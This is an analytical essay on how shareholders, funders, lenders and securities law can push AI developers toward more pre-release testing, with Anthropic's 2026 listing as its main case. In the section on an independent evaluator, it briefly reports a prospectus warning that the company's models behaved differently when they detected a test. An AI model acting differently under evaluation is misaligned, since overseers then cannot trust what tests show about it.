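- The vote binds the company. Most American proposals are only advisory.
- Everyone knows the harm and the cost. For a new model, how much harm six more weeks of tests would prevent is usually the very thing people disagree about, and managers know more about it than shareholders do.
- Voters weigh the cost as well as the harm. If they look only at the harm, they will vote for too much caution.
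- Somebody pays to put the question on the ballot. Broccardo and colleagues suggest that a fund could do this as a way of attracting customers.
- Votes follow ownership. The paper itself predicts that founders who expect this kind of pressure may protect themselves with a dual-class structure.

Broccardo and colleagues also concede that selling gets more publicity. A divestment campaign makes news each time a famous institution joins, while a vote makes news perhaps twice, when the company announces it and when the result comes out. This publicity could matter more for AI than their model accounts for, because a campaign that changes public opinion may also lead to new laws.

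### Whether index funds will use their votes

An investor with a $500,000 portfolio often doesn't vote, because a fund manager votes instead. *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (Bebchuk and Hirst, 2019) reports that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street cast an average of 25.4% of the votes at S&P 500 annual meetings in 2017. It projects from past growth that their combined share could reach about 41% by 2038.

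Bebchuk and Hirst argue that index fund managers have little incentive to oversee companies well, because a manager who improves a company keeps only a tiny fraction of the gain as fees. The managers do have some reason to care about a company's long-term value, since they hold large stakes and can't sell while the company stays in the index.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a manager's funds own 7% of every listed company, charge 0.05% a year, and could press for the six-week delay. Other listed companies would have borne half of the $95 million in avoided harm, so the delay saves them $47.5 million and costs the developer $45 million. The funds' investors gain $175,000, which is 7% of the difference. The manager's fees rise by less than $90 a year, which is too little to pay for an hour of an expert's time.

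Bebchuk and Hirst also think index managers defer too much to corporate executives. The managers have business ties with the companies they oversee, and they fear a political backlash if they use their power openly. They also want to avoid the longer disclosure form, Schedule 13D, that US law requires of large investors who try to influence control of a company. That last incentive grew stronger in February 2025, when SEC staff reinterpreted the rule, making it less clear how hard an investor can press management and still use the shorter form. Zepralka and colleagues report that many passive investors changed how they engage as a result.

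The argument has limits, because managers have legal duties to their clients and reputations to protect, and because BlackRock has begun letting some clients decide how to vote their own shares. If many clients used that option, the people voting would look more like the diversified shareholders in the model, but someone would still need to give them a good proposal to vote on.

### What happened after private engagement

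Most engagement happens in private, so researchers depend on investors who agree to share their records. *Active ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2015) uses one such record, of engagements with US public companies from 1999 to 2009. Karakaş's summary of the research, also titled *Active Ownership* (2015), describes the source as a large institutional investor with a major commitment to responsible investment. The 18% success rate in the review by Kölbel and colleagues comes from these data.

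Share prices rose more than expected after successful engagements and performed about as expected after unsuccessful ones. The average gain across all engagements was 2.3% over the year after the first contact, according to a passage of the paper quoted in Yeoh's *active ownership academic study* (2017). Engagement therefore seems to have cost shareholders nothing, even when the company refused.

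It is harder to say that the engagement caused the gain, because the investor didn't choose companies at random. It more often approached those with weak governance, which had more room to improve, and those whose other big shareholders already cared about social issues. Companies were also more likely to agree if they worried about their reputation and had the capacity to make the change. A company with money to spare may accept a request and see its shares rise without one causing the other. Comparing successful engagements with failed ones doesn't solve this, because it partly compares companies that could afford to agree with companies that couldn't.

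Evidence about what companies do is more useful for assessing safety. Broccardo and colleagues cite a plant-level study by Naaraayanan and two coauthors, which found that after environmental activist investors targeted a company with proposals, its plants released fewer toxic chemicals and less greenhouse gas. The reductions came from preventing pollution. By contrast, the study of 4,679 MSCI rating changes found no improvement in environmental practices after a downgrade. Companies may respond more to investors who name a specific problem than to a rating.

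An investor in an AI company would have trouble repeating that success, or telling whether it had done so, because outsiders can measure a factory's emissions but usually can't see what a developer tests or why. In the study by Dimson and colleagues, collaboration between investors made environmental and social requests more likely to succeed, so a joint request for published test results might be a sensible first step.

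### What AI proposals have asked for

Most of the public record comes from votes at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. AI proposals at these companies averaged 21.4% support in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). Mishra counts 18 AI proposals filed across all US companies in the first half of 2026. Thirteen went to a vote, and none passed.

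The early proposals mostly concerned misinformation. At Microsoft in December 2023, 21% of votes supported a request for a report on the subject. Krist Novoselic, the bassist of Nirvana and a long-time shareholder, presented it and accused the company of releasing generative AI without adequate guardrails. *Generative AI is in the crosshairs at Meta and Alphabet annual meetings* (Goldman, 2024) describes similar requests at those two companies. Both boards replied that they already had suitable policies, and Alphabet's cited its pre-launch testing. Shareholders could usefully have asked Alphabet what the tests found and whether they had ever delayed a product.

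By 2026 shareholder proposals on AI had spread to data centers, training data, privacy, military uses and jobs. In the best-supported AI proposal at the three companies, shareholders asked Amazon how it would meet its climate commitments while building so many data centers. Support was 18.4%, down from 20.1% in 2025. *amazon 2025 shareholder proposals* (2025), a list from the investor coalition ICCR, gives 23.2% for the 2025 vote, possibly because ICCR treats abstentions differently. In another proposal, the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, asked Alphabet and Meta to report on the risks of improperly using outside data to train AI.

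Glass Lewis, Mishra, and Zepralka and colleagues describe no 2026 proposal about how a developer tests its models for dangerous capabilities or when it would delay a release. The closest was a proposal to make the audit committee of Alphabet's board formally responsible for overseeing AI, which got 3.7% of the vote. It didn't specify what the committee should look for. Glass Lewis thinks some investors may have worried that audit committees already have too much to do. The falling averages are weak evidence about how investors would vote on frontier safety, since no proposal on it seems to have been put to them.

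The averages also don't reliably show whether investors have lost interest in AI. Proposals resubmitted in 2026 received about as much support as before. Support for the one on training data went from 9.9% to 10.2% at Meta and from 12.4% to 12.3% at Alphabet. Much of the latest fall in the average probably came from new proposals that few investors supported, including one at Amazon that received 0.001%. If the 2026 average covers ten proposals, leaving that one out would raise it from 7.6% to 8.4%.

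### Counting the votes without the founders

The percentages at Alphabet and Meta include the founders' extra votes, which makes other investors look less interested than they are. If s is a proposal's support and f is the founders' share of the voting power, then support among everyone else is

s ÷ (1 − f)

This assumes that all shareholders vote and the founders oppose the proposal. Founders held 60.8% of the votes at Meta and 52.9% at Alphabet, so for the proposal on training data:

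Meta: 10.2 ÷ 39.2 = 26.0%

Alphabet: 12.3 ÷ 47.1 = 26.1%

About a quarter of the other votes at each company supported the proposal, more than twice the share in the published results. The true figure is higher if some of the other shareholders didn't vote. If only 80% of them voted at Meta, for example, it would be about 30%.

| 2026 proposal | Company | Published support | Support without founders' votes |
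|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per share | Alphabet | 31.2% | 66% |
| One vote per share | Meta | 26.5% | 68% |
| Risks of AI training data | Alphabet | 12.3% | 26% |
| Risks of AI training data | Meta | 10.2% | 26% |
| Data centers and climate goals | Amazon | 18.4% | no extra-vote shares |
| Data centers and climate goals | Alphabet | 7.4% | 16% |
| Data centers and climate goals | Meta | 6.9% | 18% |
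| Audit committee to oversee AI | Alphabet | 3.7% | 8% |

Amazon's shareholders seemed more than twice as concerned about data centers as Alphabet's and Meta's, but most of that difference disappears when we look only at outside investors, who supported the proposal at similar rates at all three companies.

The 26.5% vote at Meta was on share structure, although some commentary treats it as a vote on AI. The adjusted figure for the training data proposal is coincidentally almost the same. About two thirds of the outside votes at both companies favored giving every share one vote. Investors evidently care much more about having power over these companies than about using it in any way sponsors have proposed so far.

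No proposal can pass at Meta or Alphabet without the founders' votes. If every other shareholder supported one, it would get 39.2% at Meta and 47.1% at Alphabet. The maximum would be 49.9% in a general vote at Anthropic and about 15% at SpaceX. A large protest vote might still embarrass managers or worry employees, but it can't put the managers' jobs at risk. At an ordinary company, that risk is a large part of what makes a protest vote effective.

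### Amazon's 0.001%

Amazon's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) suggests a more mundane explanation than Glass Lewis does for 2026's lowest level of support for an AI proposal, which looks like an overwhelming rejection. Glass Lewis cites the result as evidence that investors analyze these proposals carefully and are reluctant to override a board.

The proposal wasn't among the four shareholder proposals on the ballot, but Amazon reported that a shareholder intended to present it at the meeting. If that happened, the people holding the other shareholders' proxies planned to vote against it, using the discretion allowed by a separate SEC rule, 14a-4(c). Shareholders who had sent in the standard card couldn't use it to support the proposal. Their votes counted against it whatever they thought, so the result is almost no evidence of investors' opinions.

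The proposal also had little to do with frontier safety. United for Respect (2026), a workers' group, published its text, which asks for an advisory council made up mainly of hourly warehouse staff and other frontline workers. The council would review the use of AI and robots across Amazon, including in hiring, scheduling and firing. Those are serious subjects, but such a council would be poorly suited to judging whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

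### Why sympathetic investors vote no

Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, is the sort of investor that sponsors of shareholder proposals hope to persuade. It publishes its votes and its expectations of companies on environmental and social issues. In 2026 it voted against all four shareholder proposals on Amazon's ballot and for every director, including Rubinstein. It doesn't always side with management, though. In 2025 it supported a proposal to separate the roles of Amazon's chief executive and chair.

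Its published reasons show how hard it would be to write a safety proposal it could support. It opposed the data center proposal because it saw no significant gaps in how Amazon manages or reports the risk. It rejected a request for a report on the cost of Amazon's climate commitments as too prescriptive. A proposal for a developer to describe its safety tests could also fail for lack of a significant gap, since most large developers already publish something. A proposal for at least six weeks of testing could fail as too prescriptive. The best chance is a request for one specific fact that the company leaves out, such as how often its testers asked for more time and didn't get it.

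An investor that votes against a proposal may still care about the subject but prefer to raise it in private. But a private request that leaves no public trace puts no pressure on other developers, and the investor's clients can't judge whether it worked. Bebchuk and Hirst propose more transparency about private engagement. For AI, that would be valuable even if investors disclosed only what they had asked for and whether the company agreed.

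### The SEC's plan to end the federal rule

Until recently, a company that wanted to leave out a proposal usually asked SEC staff whether they agreed it had grounds to do so. On November 17, 2025, the staff announced that they would stop answering almost all of these requests for the 2026 season, citing a shortage of resources after that fall's government shutdown and the large amount of guidance already available. Companies still had to notify the SEC, but they no longer needed to wait for its view.

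Companies in general don't seem to have excluded proposals at a much higher rate, perhaps because they feared lawsuits. The change mattered more at Amazon, where four of the twelve proposals the company tried to exclude in 2025 still reached the ballot, but none of the seven it tried to exclude in 2026 did. Across the market, shareholders submitted about 789 proposals in 2026, down from 951 the year before. Mishra thinks the uncertainty led some sponsors to negotiate privately instead of filing, which may explain part of the decline.

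The SEC went much further in September 2026. Its *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) would abolish the rule and leave shareholder proposals to state law and companies' governing documents. The comment period closed on November 20, and the SEC could take a final vote before the 2027 proxy season.

The SEC argues that the rule exceeds the authority Congress gave the agency. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, has stressed that the underlying law is about disclosure, and he wants to reassess the rule's basic premise. Commissioner Hester Peirce thinks proposals that don't aim to increase a company's value divert resources from other investors, and that sponsors should have a meaningful economic stake. Most outside shareholders voted against every AI proposal at the three companies, which gives her some support.

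*Lobby Day* (McRitchie, 2026) sets out the opposing case for people who plan to lobby Congress. The SEC estimates that abolishing the rule would save $39.6 million a year, or about $49,000 per proposal, but it puts no dollar value on the rule's benefits. McRitchie cites research that associates passing a governance proposal with a 1.3% rise in the share price. He also warns that boards can often change company bylaws without asking shareholders, so some could keep shareholder proposals off the ballot.

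The cost argument seems weak. A year of savings across the whole American market would be less than the $50 million that one six-week delay costs in the example used here. Peirce's complaint about sponsors with trivial stakes is stronger, but the SEC could address it by raising the ownership threshold, without abolishing the rule. A court may have to settle the legal question.

The SEC also wants to amend the rule on discretionary votes that Amazon relied on. The change would let management vote shareholders' proxies against outside proposals in more situations, unless each shareholder ticked a box to prevent it. Many would probably not notice the box. Results like Amazon's 0.001% could then become common, and companies could cite them as proof that investors had considered a safety proposal and rejected it.

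The immediate loss for AI safety would be small, because shareholders have barely used the rule for that purpose. The larger loss would be in private meetings, because a developer's managers have more reason to discuss a six-week delay with an investor who can put the subject on next year's ballot. Shareholders in the newly listed SpaceX and Anthropic may lose that option before they have had much chance to use it.

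## What private backers, lenders and prospectus law can demand

People who buy a company's shares on the stock market accept its rules as they stand, but those who provide new money can negotiate first. AI developers raise large sums through private funding rounds, loans and share listings. Each time, a fairly small number of people could make the funding conditional on six more weeks of tests.

### Safety terms in private funding rounds

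Investors in a private round usually buy preferred shares, whose rights the two sides write into a contract. Several standard terms could cover safety:

- A board seat lets the investor question managers, and vote on a launch if the decision reaches the board.
- Information rights entitle the investor to regular accounts. The contract could add test results and incident reports.
- Protective provisions give investors a veto over certain decisions, such as a sale of the company. The release of a model that failed a safety test could be another.
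- Staged payments hold back part of the money until the company reaches a milestone.

Suppose investors in a $10 billion round pay half at once and half when an outside evaluator confirms that the tests are complete. A developer that launches early forfeits $5 billion and has to raise it elsewhere. Waiting would cost $50 million, so the condition changes the decision only if replacing the $5 billion would cost more than that, or 1% of the sum. If other investors are ready to put in the same amount on the same terms but without the condition, the developer can ignore it.

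Safety-minded funders have bought influence this way, but only when a company was young and a small sum was enough. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker concerned about AI risk, gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The same sum would have bought about 0.003% of Anthropic at its last private valuation.

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had a clause that was closer to a safety term. It excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most valuable work, from Microsoft's rights, and it left OpenAI's board to decide when the company had built AGI. In 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel must verify the board's decision. The clause limited who could profit from AGI but did not require anyone to test it.

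Investors have also used conditions to loosen a developer's constraints. Investors in OpenAI's 2024 funding round could ask for their money back if the company did not restructure within two years. In 2025 SoftBank reserved the right to halve a $40 billion investment if OpenAI did not restructure. OpenAI restructured that October, although its nonprofit kept control of the board. Conditional funding can evidently change how a developer is governed, and these investors wanted fewer limits on their returns.

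AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* describes investments in Anthropic by Microsoft and Nvidia that came alongside Anthropic's commitment to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's computing services. MoneyWeek's *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process* names six firms that co-led the company's last private round, including Capital Group and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC, as well as other large investors. With so many backers, Anthropic could probably have replaced any one that made difficult demands. No well-known round has made payment depend on safety tests, but most of these contracts are secret, so that is weak evidence that nobody has tried.

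### The OpenAI board crisis

On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the legal authority to do this. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat or vote on its board.

After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Microsoft, which already supplied the company's computing power, offered jobs to him and any colleagues who followed him. Thrive Capital, another investor, had been preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that deal in doubt. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

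People involved disagree about whether safety was the cause. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly misled the board, including about the company's safety processes. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and another of the four, had written a long memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against each other. Emmett Shear, who ran the company for part of that week, said the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI's new board accepted as its investigator, concluded that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

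These accounts overlap more than they seem to, because a board that can't believe what its chief executive tells it about safety reviews has a safety problem even if no particular model is in dispute. But no launch was at stake, so the episode is poor evidence that investors would overturn a decision to wait. It is much better evidence that a board's legal powers can fail when the staff, money and computers can all go elsewhere. It is hard to say how much of this was investor power, because the employees also played a part, and many of them were loyal to Altman and many had shares to sell.

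### Anthropic's trust and founder share

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's directors must weigh profit against a public benefit, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. By contrast, directors of an ordinary corporation must focus solely on shareholders' wealth, according to a Delaware ruling from July cited in *Berkeley Law professor: Anthropic's IPO puts AI accountability to the test* (Gadinis, 2026).

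The duty to weigh the public benefit is hard to enforce. Only shareholders can sue over it, and in a listed company they need at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Delaware courts also defer to directors who are well informed and have no conflict of interest. The legal form therefore protects a board that decides to wait six weeks, but it would rarely force a reluctant board to wait.

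Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can remove the four directors it elects, and its trustees have no financial interest in the company. They include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks they look like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Even if the trustees can't judge a test of biological weapons risk themselves, they could still appoint directors with that expertise.

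The seven founders get their 50.1% of the general vote from a single special share, held by a company they own. Lichtenberg explains that if most of the founders can't agree on how to use the share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The share expires if fewer than three founders remain in the holding company for 90 days.

The founders' votes greatly exceed their financial stakes, which could help safety. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, roughly 1.4% of the company. In the voting model by Broccardo and colleagues, a founder with 15% of a developer would support the six-week delay only if he valued a stranger's dollar at 12 cents or more. With a 1.4% stake, the threshold falls to about 1.2 cents. Each of Anthropic's founders has also pledged to give away 80% of their equity.

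However, all seven founders, together with a majority of voting shareholders, can dissolve the trust, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School imagines a dispute over whether to delay a model by a couple of months for testing, in which founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralize them. Mowshowitz also concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This is difficult because all seven founders must agree, but a threat to use the power might be enough.

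### What the listing changed

Anthropic's listing on November 19, 2026 did not give outside investors control, but it did give the staff's shares a public market price. NPR puts the employees' combined equity at $232 billion, and employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day. If investors saw a six-week delay as a sign of trouble and the share price fell 1%, the employees' equity would lose $2.3 billion in value. OpenAI's staff had a similar financial interest in 2023, when a much smaller share sale was expected.

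Tallarita expects investors to exert pressure when a safety decision hurts the share price, and Sarah Kreps of Cornell worries about what sudden wealth will do to Anthropic's culture. Ortutay reports experts' concern that the filing leaves the company wide leeway in measuring whether it benefits society. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors would learn more by finding out whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target than by reading the organization chart.

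Anthropic responds partly by pointing to its record. In their letter in the prospectus, the founders write that the company held back its most capable model until it had built adequate safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors." Chief executive Dario Amodei argued on the day of the listing that the money puts the company in a stronger position to do the right thing. A developer with plenty of cash can more easily afford to lose six weeks of sales than one about to run out.

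The prospectus is less bold about acting alone. Mowshowitz reads it as saying that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators but refuses to slow down unilaterally, and wants any broader pacing to apply across the industry. He also thinks it plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. The filing presents caution as a risk to investors, warning that the company's views on safety could attract hostile regulation, as quoted in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026).

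The structure protects the board from public shareholders, whether they want faster or slower launches. Two groups of investors who wanted slower launches discovered this that fall.

### Investors who asked Anthropic to wait

New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, asked Anthropic to pause its IPO until it had dealt with concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. Levine oversees pension funds worth $330 billion. But Wallstreetcn's *New York City Comptroller Urges Anthropic to Pause IPO*, citing CNBC, puts the city's stake in Anthropic at less than $10 million, so the city had little to withhold beyond future purchases. Al Bayan's *New York Comptroller Warns of Weakened Shareholder Rights in Anthropic Offering* (2026) reports that Levine repeated the warning in November and objected to weak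 shareholder rights.

Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the same access as an employee. It announced this on October 15, the day before Levine's letter made news, according to JRJ's *New York City Comptroller Levine Writes to Anthropic's Chief Executive* (2026), another Chinese report. In September, Amodei had already proposed putting outside evaluators inside the leading developers. The letter therefore probably did little to cause the change, although managers preparing to sell shares may have expected questions of this kind.

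SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, first asked Anthropic to delay its IPO over safety (Investing.com, *SOC Investment Group urges Anthropic to delay $2 trillion IPO*). It also asked Goldman Sachs, one of the banks selling the shares, and Morgan Stanley to postpone the offering. On November 10 it published a letter urging prospective investors to be cautious. The listing went ahead nine days later.

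Writing to the banks was a clever choice because a listing can't easily proceed without them, and they are liable for false statements in the prospectus unless they investigated with reasonable care. But they earn their fees when the shares sell, and a bank that insisted on a safety review would risk losing the client to a competitor.

Sustainalytics published its "high risk" label only the day before trading began, too late to affect the terms. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83, and they closed the first day at $97.17, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). Buyers at the offer price made about $13.9 billion on paper that day. A fund that refused to buy over safety concerns would have given up its portion of that gain to another investor.

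### How securities law treats safety claims

Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if a prospectus misstates an important fact or omits one needed to keep it from misleading them. They don't have to negotiate for this right or show that the company meant to deceive anyone. For statements outside the prospectus, the main antifraud rule, Rule 10b-5, requires proof of intent or recklessness.

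If a false claim about testing came to light and Anthropic's shares fell from the offer price of $83 to $73, buyers could seek up to $10 a share, or $9.8 billion across the offering. The company could reduce this by showing that something else caused the fall. Section 11 counts only losses below the offer price, so the company would have owed almost nothing under it if the shares had dropped 14% from the first day's close, to just above $83.

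Regulators have punished exaggerated claims about AI, chiefly claims about what a product could do. In 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a combined $400,000 for overstating their use of AI. In 2025 it acted against Presto Automation, whose restaurant ordering system relied on human workers far more than the company had implied. That year prosecutors also charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud for describing purchases as automated when people were making them by hand. A claim that a developer tested its model adequately is much harder to check than these, partly because there is no agreed standard for adequate testing.

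Precise claims carry more legal risk than vague ones. In 2023 an appeals court ended a shareholder class action against Goldman Sachs over statements about its integrity and devotion to clients, because the shareholders hadn't adequately linked such generic language to a later fall in the share price. The law also protects opinions if the speaker sincerely holds them and doesn't hide facts that undercut them. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements, although a half-truth can.

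Amodei promised on listing day to pace development, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe." It would be very hard to prove that a company broke this promise, since the company decides when it is confident. Lawyers will tend to prefer this wording to a sentence such as "we tested each of our flagship models for at least six weeks before release," which would be easy to check and dangerous to get wrong.

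They will also add warnings. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* counts more than 90 pages of risk disclosures in the registration statement. Investors can learn a lot from these disclosures, but the disclosures also make it harder for a buyer to claim later that they weren't warned.

Developers avoid precision for reasons besides fear of lawsuits. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that Anthropic moved from numerical to more qualitative safety thresholds in October 2024, two years before the company went public. Precise thresholds are also hard to set when the science of testing is immature.

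If managers sincerely plan to test every model for six weeks but change their minds in a crisis, breaking the promise is not necessarily fraud, because their statement was true when they made it. Investors would do better to ask for an annual factual statement about what the company did in the past year. A developer that had rushed a launch would then have to either lie, which is legally risky, or omit the statement, which investors would notice. The law would still not help a member of the public who was harmed by the model but had bought no shares.

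### Gadinis's independent evaluator

Someone outside the company would have to check such a statement. Gadinis divides what he calls corporate ordering into three tasks: choosing the company's own rules, applying them to real decisions and monitoring how well the company did. He gives Anthropic considerable credit on the first two, citing its early safety framework and its explanation for withholding a powerful model, but he thinks it remains vulnerable on monitoring.

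Gadinis wants an independent evaluator to support the trust and the board, because being insulated from the market doesn't alone ensure that they learn what is going wrong. He argues that people who find a failure are often tempted to hide it. In corporate scandals from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022, insiders knew long before outsiders did. At an AI company, failures can also be hard for insiders to detect. The prospectus warns that Anthropic's models have behaved differently when they detected a test and that its monitoring doesn't cover every deployment. Because Claude writes most of the company's code, staff may also lose track of how their own systems work.

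The idea is attractive because it does not depend on investors winning votes. An evaluator could establish whether a developer spent six weeks on tests, what its staff found and whether anyone asked for longer. But it may not work if managers choose the evaluator, pay it and can end its access, because the evaluator then has some of the same reasons to be lenient as a rater whose customers are the companies it rates. The trust could instead appoint the evaluator for a fixed term, with a right to publish its main conclusions.

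METR's access is a substantial start, but Anthropic granted it voluntarily. A funder could ask the company to make the access permanent and to announce any withdrawal. That seems a better use of bargaining power than demanding a fixed number of weeks, because the right number might vary by model.

### What lenders and credit raters examine

Lenders ought to be more cautious than shareholders, because they get back at most what they lent plus interest. If an early launch earns a company $50 million but adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of bankruptcy, its lenders get none of the $50 million. If they hold $10 billion of debt and would recover 40% of it in a bankruptcy, the launch adds $6 million to their expected loss.

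A loan contract could protect them. Covenants commonly require a borrower to supply accounts and limit its further borrowing, and the lender can demand early repayment if the borrower breaks a covenant. Some companies have tied their interest rate to their conduct. The Italian energy company Enel had to pay an extra 0.25 percentage points on some of its bonds after it missed a 2023 emissions target. The same penalty on $10 billion of an AI developer's bonds would be $25 million a year and would match the cost of the six-week delay in two years. No major AI developer is known to have sold bonds whose interest depends on safety tests.

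GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI* describes free cash flow and leverage as credit raters' traditional measures, and notes that a high share price can't repay a debt. The six-week delay hardly matters on those measures, because $50 million is less than 0.1% of the $65 billion in annualized revenue that Anthropic had reached by July. A government order that took its best model off the market would matter far more. Credit raters therefore have a reason to ask about safety, but mainly about failures large enough to interrupt debt payments.

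GlobalCapital cites a report that Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs were lobbying rating agencies to give Anthropic and OpenAI investment-grade ratings after the two companies listed. SpaceX already had such ratings despite its losses, helped by $94 billion of cash against $66 billion of liabilities. Investment-grade bonds usually carry few covenants, so lenders have less say over highly rated borrowers than over riskier ones.

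### Whether any funder can insist

SpaceX's June bond sale shows how little effect one lender's refusal has. Lenders who placed $65 billion of the roughly $90 billion in orders, or 72%, could have withdrawn and SpaceX would still have sold all $25 billion of its bonds. The share that could have withdrawn is probably lower, because investors often order more than they want when they expect to receive only part of it, but no single fund accounts for close to that share.

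Anthropic is in a similar position for now. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion before the listing, nearly twice what it owed under contracts due within a year. The suppliers of its computing power have more influence than any fund, because chips are harder to replace than money. Amazon and Google own shares that generally carry no votes, but they have influence as suppliers. These suppliers earn more when Anthropic's models are on sale, however, so they have little reason to ask it to delay a release.

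This could change as Anthropic's spending commitments come due. In *The SEC Should Block Anthropic's IPO to Protect the Public*, Scherer (2026) puts them at nearly $900 billion, most of them stretching into the 2030s, and fears that workers and retirees will bear the losses if revenue falls short. The cash Anthropic had before listing would cover about a seventh of that sum. If growth disappoints, it will have to go back to investors who can easily refuse, and they could then demand almost any contract terms. They would also worry about getting their money back, so they would be more likely to ask for an earlier launch than for six more weeks of tests.

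## How companies and funds improve ratings without changing conduct

An investor who can't insist on six more weeks of tests can still reward developers that seem careful. The reward goes to the right companies only if it is based on costly signals, which are actions that careless companies would find too expensive to copy.

The economist Michael Spence set out the idea in 1973, using education as his example. A degree can tell employers that a worker is able even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as able students find the degree easier to earn. For an investor's screen, the condition is

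careful company's cost < reward < careless company's cost

Suppose that passing a screen is worth $50 million to an AI developer, through a higher share price or cheaper loans. Investors could ask for one of three things, with these invented costs:

| Requirement | Careful company's cost | Careless company's cost | Who meets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy document | $1 million | $1 million | Both |
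| Outside audit | $30 million | $80 million | Only the careful company |
| Long release delay | $500 million | $500 million | Neither |

Both companies publish the policy, so investors learn nothing from it. The delay costs ten times as much as the six-week delay in earlier examples, perhaps because a rival is about to launch. Neither company will spend $500 million to earn $50 million, so refusing to wait doesn't show that a company is careless.

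Only the audit lets investors tell the two companies apart. It costs the careless company more because that company skipped some of its tests and would have to run them before the auditors arrived. But the audit may not change what either company does, since the careful company was already running its tests and now spends $30 million to prove it, while the careless company turns down the audit and carries on as before. The earlier evidence on the growth channel suggests that investors would do little to slow the careless company by moving their money.

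With a reward of $90 million, the careless company would take the audit too. Investors could then no longer use the audit to tell the companies apart, as they can when the reward is between $30 million and $80 million. The larger reward would still improve the careless company's conduct if the $80 million pays for the missing tests. If it pays for consultants who tidy up the records, the company's conduct would not change.

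### What happened when Sustainalytics changed its weights

Companies can also raise a score through new policies, disclosures or lobbying of the rater, without a matching change in conduct. This is called ratings management, and it is hard to detect because a higher score might reflect better conduct. Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2024), in *ESG Ratings Management*, studied it using the rating method that Sustainalytics used until October 2019. Under that method, a company's rating was a weighted sum of its scores, from 0 to 100, on dozens of criteria. Sustainalytics changed the weights from time to time and published new ratings every month.

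When a criterion gains weight in a rating, a company that cares about its rating can be expected to improve on it. The speed of the improvement can help show whether the company changed its conduct, because cutting pollution usually takes months or years, while writing a policy on pollution can take days.

The researchers followed 300 companies from August 2009 to September 2019. When a criterion's weight increased, companies' scores on it rose in the same month. On average, the weight rose from 1.54% to 1.98% of the total, and the score from 46.2 to 47.2. Scores didn't drop when a criterion's weight decreased.

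The average change of one point out of 100 probably reflects large jumps in a few companies' scores, because most scores stayed the same from one month to the next and the most common scores were 0 and 100.

For example, between September and October 2011, nine of one anonymous company's 23 environmental criteria gained weight, and its scores rose on five of the 23. All five concerned programs, such as one to reduce water use, but only two of them had gained weight, and one had lost some. This looks like a general update of the company's file. Such updates could easily produce a misleading pattern if Sustainalytics tended to make them at the same time as it changed weights.

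Cornaggia and Cornaggia addressed this problem by comparing different criteria for the same company in the same month. They also controlled for the company's usual score on each criterion and for changes in other companies' scores on it. An extra percentage point of weight on a criterion was still associated with a score 0.9 points higher.

The effect was largest for "preparedness" criteria, which mostly measure whether a company has a policy or program, such as one on money laundering. It was weaker for disclosure criteria and for performance criteria such as employee turnover.

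The estimate for governance criteria as a group was positive (0.75) but too imprecise to distinguish from zero, or from an effect larger than the environmental one. It therefore doesn't show whether the governance reforms that followed MSCI downgrades were real.

### Four explanations for the same-month rise

To test whether companies had made real, rapid improvements, the researchers used data from RepRisk, a firm that tracks news of corporate misconduct. They split each score into the part that the criterion's weight could predict and the rest. A higher predicted part was not associated with fewer incidents over the next twelve months, even when they counted serious incidents more heavily.

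They also compared environmental scores with the toxic chemicals that companies reported to the US Environmental Protection Agency, up to two years later. Of 42 comparisons, three showed a link at the 10% significance level, and chance alone would produce about four.

These tests would miss a modest improvement. Each company was rated on about 20 environmental criteria at a time, so better conduct on one might hardly affect its total number of environmental incidents. The rest of the score didn't predict fewer incidents either, so either the scores were a poor measure of conduct or the incident data were too coarse to show the link. The speed of the response is better evidence against real reform than the incident counts are.

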